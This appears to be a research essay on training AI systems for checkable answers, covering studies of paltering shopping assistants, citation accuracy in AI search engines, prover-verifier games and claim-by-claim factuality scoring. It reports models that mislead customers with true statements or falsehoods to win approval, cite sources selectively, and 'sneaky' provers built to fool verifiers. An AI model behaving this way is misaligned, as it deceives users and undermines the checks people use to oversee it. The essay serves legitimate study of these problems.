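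People also seem to be less skeptical than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Someone who asks a chatbot about a treatment or a contract seldom gets such feedback, because she may never learn what the answer left out.

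Researchers at both DeepMind and OpenAI suggested debate as a remedy, in which another model looks for evidence against the claim. This gives the reader some of the knowledge she lacks, but how much it helps depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches. If a reader takes the five studies as the whole record and the opponent finds one of the six negative studies, her confidence in the claim falls only from 97% to 93%. It falls to 70% if the opponent finds three, 50% if it finds four, and 16% if it finds all six. An opponent that stops after finding one negative study would make the answer look balanced but leave the reader badly mistaken.

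### Misleading simulated shoppers with true statements

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models palter, or mislead with true statements, before and after training on feedback. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth.

The models, Meta's small Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acted as a shopping assistant. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer who needed one particular feature chose among three products, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners. The assistant could see some or all of the products' features, while the customer saw only the prices and had to ask about the features.

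The group had already trained these models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *RLHS* used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, replaced the human. It played the customer and chose which of two conversations it preferred at the end of the chat, before learning whether the purchase met its needs. The reward therefore depended on a simulated customer's immediate approval and not on whether anyone could verify the assistant's statements, so the results are only indirect evidence about training for checkability.

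The researchers asked another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to judge whether each response was paltering, which they defined as misleading the audience with technically true statements that intentionally leave out key context. After training, paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, and the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%. Paltering rose much less on two sets of questions unlike those in training, by 7.9% on advice from various kinds of assistants and 4.1% on politics.

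In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Options A ($363) and C ($302) both have one. Option B costs $268, but its listing doesn't specify the filter type. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended C. Afterward it called B the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", praised its bagless design, and described C as "also a great option" but more expensive. It never mentioned that C definitely has the filter and that B might not.

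A strict fact-checker would pass most of that answer, but not the assistant's claim that B is a popular choice among customers, because nothing in its product information supports this.

The researchers also estimated how much harm paltering did. They scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying vacuum cleaner C would score 1 and buying A would score 0.83. Before training, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in this score, after controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the drop was 0.89, nearly the difference between the best possible purchase and none, and paltering had become the most harmful of the four. These are statistical associations between a label and an outcome, so some of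 the increase could reflect a change in the situations where the assistant paltered.

The labels are uncertain. When ten people judged each of 30 responses for paltering, they agreed little more than by chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge matched the majority on 70% of the responses, and on all of those where at least eight of the ten people agreed. These people saw only the customer's question and the assistant's reply, without the facts that the assistant had held back. Their disagreement may partly reflect the problem under study, since it is hard to spot an omission without knowing what could have been said.

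Training on approval also produced many plain falsehoods. When the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the rate at which Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterward. When the listing didn't specify the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A reward that compared each statement with the product listing would have penalized all of these claims, so checking would have removed much of the harm. The same reward would not have penalized a response containing only true statements and omissions. A model under pressure to please customers but unable to lie to them might mislead them with true statements more often. Neither paper tested this combination.

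The earlier paper offers a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone noticing the omission. Liang and colleagues had the simulated customer rate the conversation only after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. When customers rated immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero, but both rose when customers rated after the outcome. Similarly, once the owner in the payroll case had received the bill, she would give a poor rating to an answer that hid the leaving fee. However, simulating that bill in advance requires a model of the world that includes the fee. A product table supplies the relevant facts in a shopping game, but nobody has such a table for most advice.

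### Omission in more recent systems

Tests from the past year suggest that AI search tools now fairly rarely give unfaithful citations, meaning ones that don't support their claims. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave seven configurations of search-assisted models the same search results. When a model relied on the short snippets in the results list, 6.4% of citations were unfaithful, compared with 2.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Among open questions with a source, 27 of 33 citations for the main claim were unfaithful when the answer was out of date, compared with 6 of 694 when it was current. A citation check would catch a good many wrong answers, which is a point in favor of rewarding citations that pass it.

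Selection remains a problem even when every citation is genuine. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave eleven models from three companies random panels of thirty real papers and asked them to choose at most ten. The researchers replaced the authors' names, reassigned the years and hid the journals and citation counts, so the models had to choose by title and abstract. All eleven concentrated on the same narrow group of papers. Eight experts who chose from the same panels showed no comparable shared preference. A reader who consulted several of these models as a safeguard would get less independent evidence than she might think. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the favored papers gave a misleading picture or that any particular kind of training caused the preference.

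Models also leave out evidence they have been given. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts marked which of sixteen retrieved passages were relevant to a medical question. Llama-3.1 left out nearly two-thirds of the relevant passages, citing 1.2 of them per question on average, and GPT-4o cited 1.8. Both also cited many irrelevant passages, which looks more like poor reading than an attempt to persuade, but a missing warning affects a patient the same way in either case. Both models are now old, and a more capable one might omit less by accident.

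Readers are unlikely to find these gaps by checking the cited sources. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten search-assisted models, using instructions that didn't specify how many sources to cite, and extracted about 1.27 million citations, or roughly eleven per answer. Checking all eleven would take a reader some time and would tell her only about the sources the model cited.

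None of these tests compared the same model with and without a reward for verifiable quotations, so they don't show whether such a reward increases omission. That comparison would need a way to count omissions, and the rules in *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, are a possible starting point. If an agent imports eight of ten files, the judge records a falsehood if it reports importing all ten, but no deception if it reports that two failed. Leaving out a fact can also count as deception, but only if the fact was material and the agent's own records prove that the agent knew it. The reader of the four positive studies had no such record of the evidence that the speaker held. A developer could keep a similar record of every page that a search tool opened, and check its answers against the pages that it didn't quote.

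## Cited search answers: easier to verify, less useful to readers

By early 2023, several companies had public search engines that used a language model to write answers with links to web pages, much as GopherCite attached quotations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four of them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. The engine with the most accurate citations gave the answers that readers found least useful.

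### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues put the same 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Many were real Google searches. Others were harder to answer from a single page, such as debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four crowd workers judged the answers, taking about four minutes over each one that had citations. A worker first rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query", which the researchers call perceived utility. Only then did the worker check the cited pages, for two measures:

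- Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. The researchers counted even obvious statements, such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if no single citation supports all of it but together they do.

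On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

| Engine | Citation precision (%) | Citation recall (%) | Perceived utility (1–5) | Similarity to the cited text (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 58.7 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
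| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 68.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 67.6 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 11.1 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

The last column shows BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences an answer shares with the evidence behind it. Across the four engines, the correlation between precision and perceived utility was −0.96, where −1 would mean that the four points lay exactly on a downward-sloping line.

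Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains this pattern. A sentence copied from a page is almost always supported by that page, but it may not answer the user's question. They asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Ordinary search results for that question were about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied statements about biology from its sources. Its citations were accurate, but it didn't answer the question about society.

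Copying explains Bing Chat's results better than those of the other three engines. perplexity.ai copied least, yet its citations were slightly more accurate than NeevaAI's. Four engines are also too few to establish a pattern. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, samples of four will still show a correlation of at least 0.96, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. A bigger problem is that the engines differed in much besides copying. NeevaAI, for example, declined to answer 23% of the questions, while the others answered nearly all of them. The average ratings also differed by less than a third of a point. And nobody trained or altered an engine for the audit, so it can't show what rewarding accurate citations would do.

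A comparison of question types shows the opposite pattern. Google searches that Wikipedia answers at some length had higher perceived utility than questions from the other sources (4.59 against 4.43) and higher citation precision (76.1% against 72.3%). Precision was lowest, at 67.8%, on the All Souls essay questions, which call for the most judgment. So answers can be both accurately cited and useful when a page already contains what the user wants, and the conflict between the two should be worst when no page does.

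Workers rated the answers before opening the sources, so they had little reason to mark down a claim that sounded useful but had no support. YouChat got the highest rating although citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether answers were true, and answers with accurate citations may have received lower ratings partly because unsupported claims appealed to the workers.

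### The same quotations, rewritten more and more freely

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, came closer to isolating the effect of copying. They compared five ways of answering a question from the same source passages:

- Extracts are a list of passages of about 1,000 characters each, like an expanded page of search results.
- A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with as few other words as possible.
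- A paraphrased answer gives the same information in new words and neither drops nor adds any.
- An entailed answer may cut, combine and draw conclusions, but claims no more than its quotations imply.
- An abstractive answer may also add claims that have no source.

GPT-4 first wrote the quoted answer, then revised it as instructed into each of the last three forms. The researchers also tested two systems that could look for citations after writing: GPT-4 with a Google citation tool, and Google's Gemini app as it was in August and September 2024.

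The 480 questions included ordinary Google searches, requests to explain something to a third-grader, questions that required facts from several pages, and consumers' medical questions. Thirty-one crowd workers rated each answer's perceived utility from 1 to 3, considering whether it addressed the question, was concise and suited the reader. They also judged citation coverage, the share of sentences whose citations support every claim in them, a measure similar to the earlier audit's recall. The researchers timed these checks.

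Between the extracts and GPT-4 with citations added afterward, perceived utility rose by over 200% and coverage fell by over 50%. Workers took three times as long to check a sentence from the second as one from a quoted answer. (An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so the utility figure must rest on rescaled ratings or be loose, but the gain was clearly large.)

| Form of answer | Sentences with full support (%) | Average length (words) |
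|---|---|---|
| Extracts | 100, by definition | 236 |
| Quoted | 90 | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89 | 60 |
| Entailed | 85 | 33 |
| Abstractive | 76 | 38 |
| GPT-4, citations added afterward | 43 | 34 |
| Gemini | 15 | 48 |

The shares for the four middle forms follow from the paper's counts of sentences without full support. They show that the trade-off is small at first. Trimming the extracts to quotations removed three quarters of the words and raised perceived utility significantly, and workers could check the quotations faster than any rewritten form. Going from quoted to entailed answers lowered coverage by another five points. When a quoted answer had missed the top utility rating, the entailed version got it 90% of the time, though a second rating would have raised some of those scores anyway. Most of the drop in coverage came later, when the model added claims of its own or looked for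 citations after writing. Checking time rose sooner, with paraphrasing alone adding more than 40%.

Citation precision stayed between 95% and 100% in every version that GPT-4 built from quotations it had already chosen. This is good evidence that the −0.96 correlation does not always hold. A model can rewrite freely and still cite accurately if it chooses its evidence first.

One question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted answer gave four quotations identifying one director as Argentine and the other as British, but it didn't state the conclusion. The entailed answer began with "No". About half of the weaker quoted answers to questions of this kind failed because they gave premises without the conclusion. The payroll example has the same omission, but here "no" follows logically from the directors' nationalities, so a checker can confirm it. The entailed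 form recovers conclusions that the sources imply, but it would still exclude the owner's answer, because no clause in her contract implies that switching now is a mistake.

Rewriting can also change a source's meaning without adding an obviously new claim. In response to a third-grader's question about the Episcopal Church, the entailed answer said that church members "work together to make sure everyone agrees", but the sentence it cited says only that the church emphasizes shared authority.

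Copying a source's words can also mislead. Only 3 of the 1,383 citations examined in quoted answers failed, but all three took words out of context. In one, GPT-4 quoted a statement about property rights in India that was an option in a multiple-choice question. Memon and West (2024) describe a worse case in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*. In November 2023, Google's experimental AI search stated, partly in the exact words of a newspaper article, that women who had an abortion were four times more likely to develop an infection. The article gave that risk for women whose waters had broken too early and who had *not* ended the pregnancy.

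Worledge and colleagues removed the citation marks before workers rated utility, so the ratings leave out any value readers place on being able to check an answer. That value may be considerable, because in their survey of 200 people, users preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions. A patient who had to act on a medical answer might well prefer the clumsy quoted version.

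### Citations in current tools

Search tools now also write long research reports, but their citations are less reliable than they look. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) and fetched the page behind each citation. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. The cited pages supported the claims less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

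As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over the same range, the share of links that worked and the share of cited pages that were on topic both stayed above 92%. A hurried reader can quickly confirm that a link works and leads to the right subject, so the reports still looked well supported even though their sources backed a smaller share of the claims.

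These percentages depend heavily on the test. A language model made the judgments, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of them. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which lowers a model's score when the citation applies only to the last sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two other tests. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These numbers don't establish a trend since 2023.

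None of those tests shows whether more accurate citations make answers less useful. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, because it measured both citation accuracy and the share of statements relevant to the question. It tested nine public search and research tools on 303 questions in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best on both measures, with 87.5% of its statements relevant and 79.1% of its citations accurate. Across the six configurations in the paper's table of research tools, which includes GPT-5's ordinary web search, the correlation between the two measures is about +0.5.

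The inverse relationship found in 2023 therefore doesn't reappear, but this evidence is just as weak. Excluding GPT-5's deep research mode, the correlation drops to about zero. GPT-5 was also the judge, and its ratings of whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62). Relevance is also a weak measure of usefulness, since a statement can count as relevant without helping anyone make a decision.

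Accurate citations did not make the reports balanced. On debate questions, 55% of the answers from GPT-5's deep research mode gave arguments for only one side, as did 63% to 95% of the answers from each of the other five configurations. Checking each citation would miss this one-sidedness, just as it would miss the negative studies in the earlier treatment example.

The AI summaries above Google's search results became more accurate but less checkable when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check claims, tested the summaries at the request of the New York Times. The share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. With Gemini 3, about 91% of the summaries were correct, but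 only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

Someone who wants a single fact is better off with a correct answer and a poor link than with a wrong answer and a good one, so the newer summaries were probably more useful. The audit gives no reason to think that weaker support caused the gain. Google replied that the study has "serious holes", according to The Decoder. One limitation is that Oumi's checker read only each link's highlighted passage and the page's title and address, while Google's model may have used more of the page.

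### What readers' votes reward

Users' votes give developers little reason to make citations more accurate. Besides the similar coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations, *Search Arena* found no significant association between votes and the number of citations that contradicted the claims they were attached to. This result is a correlation, and the researchers labeled whether citations supported the claims in only about 800 conversations. Still, if voters had been reading the cited pages, answers with contradictory citations should have received fewer votes.

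These voters judged answers to their own questions, so they were better placed than crowd workers to say what was useful. Only 19% of the questions were factual lookups. The rest asked for things like recommendations, analysis or guidance, where there is less likely to be a page with an answer ready to copy. Even so, answers to requests for recommendations averaged 6.9 citations, compared with 5.7 for factual lookups.

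Voters don't simply prefer longer reference lists, though. Reasoning models cited fewer pages than similar non-reasoning models, apparently because they discarded irrelevant ones, yet voters generally preferred the reasoning models. In a separate test on ordinary chat questions, the researchers hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. Voters preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. Search did help on factual lookups, which suggests that part of its value there comes from the content rather than the visible sources.

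### What a reward for accurate citations would favor

If a developer trained a model only to maximize citation precision, the easiest way to score well would be to copy a sentence and cite its page, as Bing Chat's figures suggest. The model could also stop citing whenever it was unsure, because precision counts only the citations an answer contains.

In the payroll example, three facts copied from the contract and the price list, with one citation each, have a precision of 100%. If the model adds its judgment that switching now is a mistake, without a citation, precision is still 100%. If it cites the contract's leaving fee as the reason, precision falls to 75%, because the contract supports the fee but not the conclusion. Rewarding precision would therefore not penalize the advice, but it would discourage the model from pointing the owner to the clause behind it.

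Adding recall to the reward brings back the incentive to delete the judgment, because recall counts the judgment as an unsupported statement. Copying would still get a perfect score on both measures.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Worledge and colleagues trained a model on such a reward, so these are predictions from the definitions. Real training would also include other pressures, such as ratings of relevance. GPT-4 produced concise answers with accurate citations from instructions alone, so rewarding both qualities could plausibly preserve both where the sources imply the answer. For advice like the owner's, the developer would have to exempt the judgment from the citation check and check only the facts behind it. The model might then learn to phrase doubtful facts as opinions.

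## Training mathematical solutions to be checkable: the loss of accuracy

The most direct way to test whether training for checkability reduces accuracy is to compare a model trained only to be correct with one trained to be both correct and checkable. Kirchner and colleagues did this at OpenAI in 2024, using grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. People could judge the checkable model's solutions more reliably, but it solved fewer problems than the other model.

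### The prover–verifier game

The method adapts the prover–verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large language model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Both models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training used about a thousand times as much computing power as the verifier's.

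The prover's instructions give it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly, which exposes the verifier's weaknesses. Training runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.
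2. They train the prover in both roles, by reinforcement learning against that verifier.
3. They add the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data. Then they start again from fresh copies of both models.

One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father. He is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is three. The answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36, which is an obvious arithmetic error. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. That arithmetic is correct, so a checker has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

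The game is designed to achieve completeness (the helpful prover is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions) and soundness (the verifier rejects every incorrect solution). Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when the game is in equilibrium, with the verifier moving first and the prover giving its best response. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any solution, and training real networks may not reach an equilibrium. In practice, the researchers looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that was hard to fool with a limited amount of adversarial training.

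The reward that worked best in practice differs from the theoretical one. For each solution, the researchers calculated V′, the verifier's score minus its average score for several solutions to the same problem.

| Verifier's score | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Correct | V′ | −V′ |
| Above average | Incorrect | −V′ | V′ |
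| Average or below | Either | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores below average therefore gets −1, while an incorrect one that scores 0.3 above average gets only −0.3. The reward penalizes correct solutions that are hard to check, much as a reward for the share of verified claims would penalize the advice in the payroll example.

Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it made training work better. They also tried a reward for the helpful role that always ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one, but with that reward the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics.

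### How accuracy and human checking changed

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover with a reward for correct final answers and no verifier. Its solutions grew longer and included several ways of working each problem. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still correct.

The researchers then tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 paid workers 45 seconds to judge each one and asked them to assess the whole solution, not just the final answer. The workers saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and weren't told whether their judgments were right. They made 15,983 judgments, and the researchers excluded four workers who did no better than chance.

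According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as they did judging those from a less optimized model. They also took longer. With checkability training, people's speed and accuracy improved from round to round, and by the end they judged the solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's.

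Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the checkable model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI states that the checkable model improved half as much as the other model, which would put the starting model's accuracy at about 40%.

The 20-point loss of accuracy is the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues credit the idea to their co-author Jan Leike. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike defined an alignment tax as any extra cost of aligning an AI system, and a performance tax as a loss of ability compared with an unaligned system. He warned that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would go elsewhere.

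The unavoidable loss of accuracy may be smaller than twenty points. A single network played both roles, so it was also learning to write wrong solutions. The helpful prover's accuracy fell toward the end of each round, and the researchers suspect the shared network was the cause. The model also used the same written steps to work out its answer and to explain it, so requiring readable steps could have limited its reasoning. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more readable, although they knew of no principled way to choose when.

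The result also depends on the verifier's size. When the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues caution that they hadn't tuned their settings for these sizes.

### Weighing lost accuracy against easier checking

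A user needs the answers to be right and needs to know which ones to trust. In a made-up example, a user checks 100 solutions and misjudges 10% of those from the checkable model and 20% of those from the model trained only for correctness. The ratio between these error rates matches the one in the human test.

| Model | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
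|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable, 60% accurate | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Correctness only, 80% accurate | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Both advantages: 80% accurate, 10% misjudged | 72 | 8 | 2 | 18 |

She accepts four wrong answers from either model, because the checkable model makes twice as many mistakes but she misses half as large a share of them. She gets ten more right answers from the model trained only for correctness. The checkable model gives her more right answers only if her error rates are above 20% and 40%.

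This calculation is unfair to the checkable model in one respect. People's judgment of the other model's solutions worsened most on the problems that model often got wrong, so they would probably accept more than four of its wrong answers. Also, if a future system might deliberately mislead users, they could reasonably give up some right answers for a better chance of detecting the wrong ones.

A pilot study provides some evidence that the training also made misleading solutions more effective. People became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds. But only ten people took part. They also saw the rounds in order over a month, so the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have distorted the results.

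### One model to solve, another to explain

A developer would want the outcome in the last row of the table, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested using two models to achieve it. One could solve the problem without having to make its working readable, and the other could turn that working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built such a system.

The researchers first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, received the problem and the solver's working and wrote a new solution. The translator was rewarded in its faithful role for convincing the verifier while keeping the solver's final answer, right or wrong, and in its sneaky role for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. The solver and translator were both versions of Llama-2-7b, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

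| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b before this training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3 |

The drop from 57.0% to 56.9% is a difference of one problem, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared in this test. But this was nearly guaranteed, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time.

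Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but they compared only the final answers. They instructed the translator to keep the solver's reasoning too, without measuring whether it did. A translator could write a tidy derivation unrelated to how the solver reached its answer. The reader could still check the derivation, but she wouldn't learn from it how the solver works or whether to trust the solver on the next problem.

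Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the new solutions easier to check. They observe that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter isn't always clearer. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver wrote 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gave 42 books for yesterday and 3 × 42 = 126 for today, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

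In the same round, the sneaky translator wrote the same two steps, both true, and gave the answer as 126. Both solutions leave out the line that would show which one is right, so a reader has to work it out herself. That is easy for this problem about library books, but on a problem she couldn't solve alone, she might need that line.

Kim and Lee also prove that their game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the translator, and no incorrect solution can fool the verifier. Unlike the original definition of completeness, theirs doesn't require the system to be right about everything. This is more realistic, since a model can write checkable solutions to the problems it gets right and still fail on others.

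However, the theorem puts no limit on the verifier's ability. A verifier that solved every problem itself and ignored the reasoning would satisfy the theorem, even if the translator wrote only "168". Kirchner and colleagues' theorem has the same gap. Getting readable solutions from the game therefore depends on the verifier being too weak to solve the problems unaided, which neither theorem assumes.

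The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator had to explain those answers too. In the theory, the translator earns more for making a wrong answer more convincing, and the verifier is the only check on this. Kim and Lee changed the reward in training so that a very convincing explanation of a wrong answer earned less than one that scored just above average. But with their settings, an explanation that scored below average earned least of all. The reward therefore didn't simply favor explanations in which a reader could spot the solver's mistake.

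The 22.3% is also weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by training for checkability. Kim and Lee's version of the original game kept about 27% of the improvement that training for correctness produced, while OpenAI's kept half. Kim and Lee used much smaller models, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, and changed the training algorithm and the verifier's loss function. Their prover also had to explain each problem as it solved it, while the translator worked from a finished solution. They acknowledge that the lack of reasoning before the proof may be another main cause of the loss.

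Even if translation preserves accuracy, it requires extra computation. Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by the extra computation a system needs to recover its former performance. A model that has to generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. In these terms, Kim and Lee exchanged a loss of accuracy for the computation needed to write every solution twice. That would be a good trade for many users, since they can buy more computation but may not notice a wrong answer.

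### Other evidence on accuracy and legibility

Later projects examined reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models the first part of a larger model's working and counted how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. They used working from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. Working from more accurate models tended to help the small models less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness.

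More accurate models were not consistently less helpful. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first. The correlation between accuracy and helpfulness, calculated only from the 12 models' overall ranks, is about −0.17, which is too weak to support a conclusion with so few models. The models also differed in many other ways, and the readers were small models, not people.

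Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that accuracy dropped sharply when models could use only the legible parts of their own working, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But across repeated attempts at the same question, illegible working showed no real correlation with better performance, so legible working might do just as well. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment on DeepSeek's R1 model through a different hosting company, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, so some of the illegibility may not have come from training.

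There is more direct evidence that rewarding only correct answers doesn't keep a model's reasoning readable. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from late 2025, trained models on mathematics under various settings. Some models, especially those trained with more random sampling, reached high accuracy while writing nonsensical text.

A second reward doesn't have to reduce accuracy. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for correct results with one for resembling human examples. On bug fixing, the resulting model made much smaller edits than one trained only for correctness and solved as many problems. The second reward was meant to encourage natural style and structure, not checkability, but smaller edits are usually easier to review.

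### What school mathematics leaves out

The legibility tax is a loss of accuracy, not of judgment, because every problem in these experiments has one known answer and a solution that doesn't give it counts as incorrect. The helpful prover therefore couldn't raise its reward by leaving out the conclusion or answering an easier question. The closest thing to filler in the checkable solutions is their restatement of the problem. After five rounds, for example, the prover first wrote that it would calculate Aliya's age, then wrote that the question gives it as 3.

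The experiments with prover–verifier games show that a reward for passing a check can lower the quality of the answers even when correctness is also rewarded. A user who asked about Shawna's father would get an explanation that is easier to follow but less likely to be right. The experiments don't show a streetlight effect in which content a model includes.

The method also needs known answers, which draws developers toward tasks that have them. Kirchner and colleagues tested rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score. Although the verifier had learned from known answers and improved in each round, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed against most verifiers, and the researchers ended a round once it fell below 20%. For a question like the payroll one, even the verifier would have no correct answers to learn from.

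Clearer working also helps less when the difficulty isn't in following the steps. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether a larger model's working was correct. The small models judged mathematical working better when it had also helped small models finish the problem. On graduate-level science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for the working's length. They think the small models lacked facts that no chain of reasoning could supply. The payroll customer has partly the same problem, because the working can show her the leaving fee but not how much disruption her firm can stand.

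Kim and Lee's division of labor might still be useful for advice. A developer could let one model decide whether the owner should switch, and reward a second for giving the reasons in checkable form without changing the recommendation. The second model would have no incentive to delete the advice, because that would count as a failure. However, it might offer plausible reasons that weren't behind the first model's decision. The developer could test for this by removing the leaving fee from the contract and asking again. If the first model still advised against switching, the fee probably wasn't the deciding reason.

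## Rewarding the share of true claims in long answers

Unlike a school mathematics problem, which has one known answer, a biography or an explanation of credit-card interest contains dozens of statements and has no answer key. To reward truth in such answers, researchers usually split each answer into claims and look for evidence for each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports, and detail level is the number of supported claims. When researchers at Meta trained a model on factual precision alone, its answers contained far fewer unsupported claims, but a judge model usually preferred the answers it had given before training.

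### How software checks an answer claim by claim

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe the tool that the Meta researchers used. VeriScore works in three steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state. It also reads the neighboring sentences, so that it can replace "he" or "the company" with a name.
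2. The software sends each claim to Google as a search query and collects the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.
3. Another language model decides whether those results support the claim. Every part of the claim needs support.

*VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version, adds that reliable sources such as Wikipedia should be able to confirm a verifiable claim.

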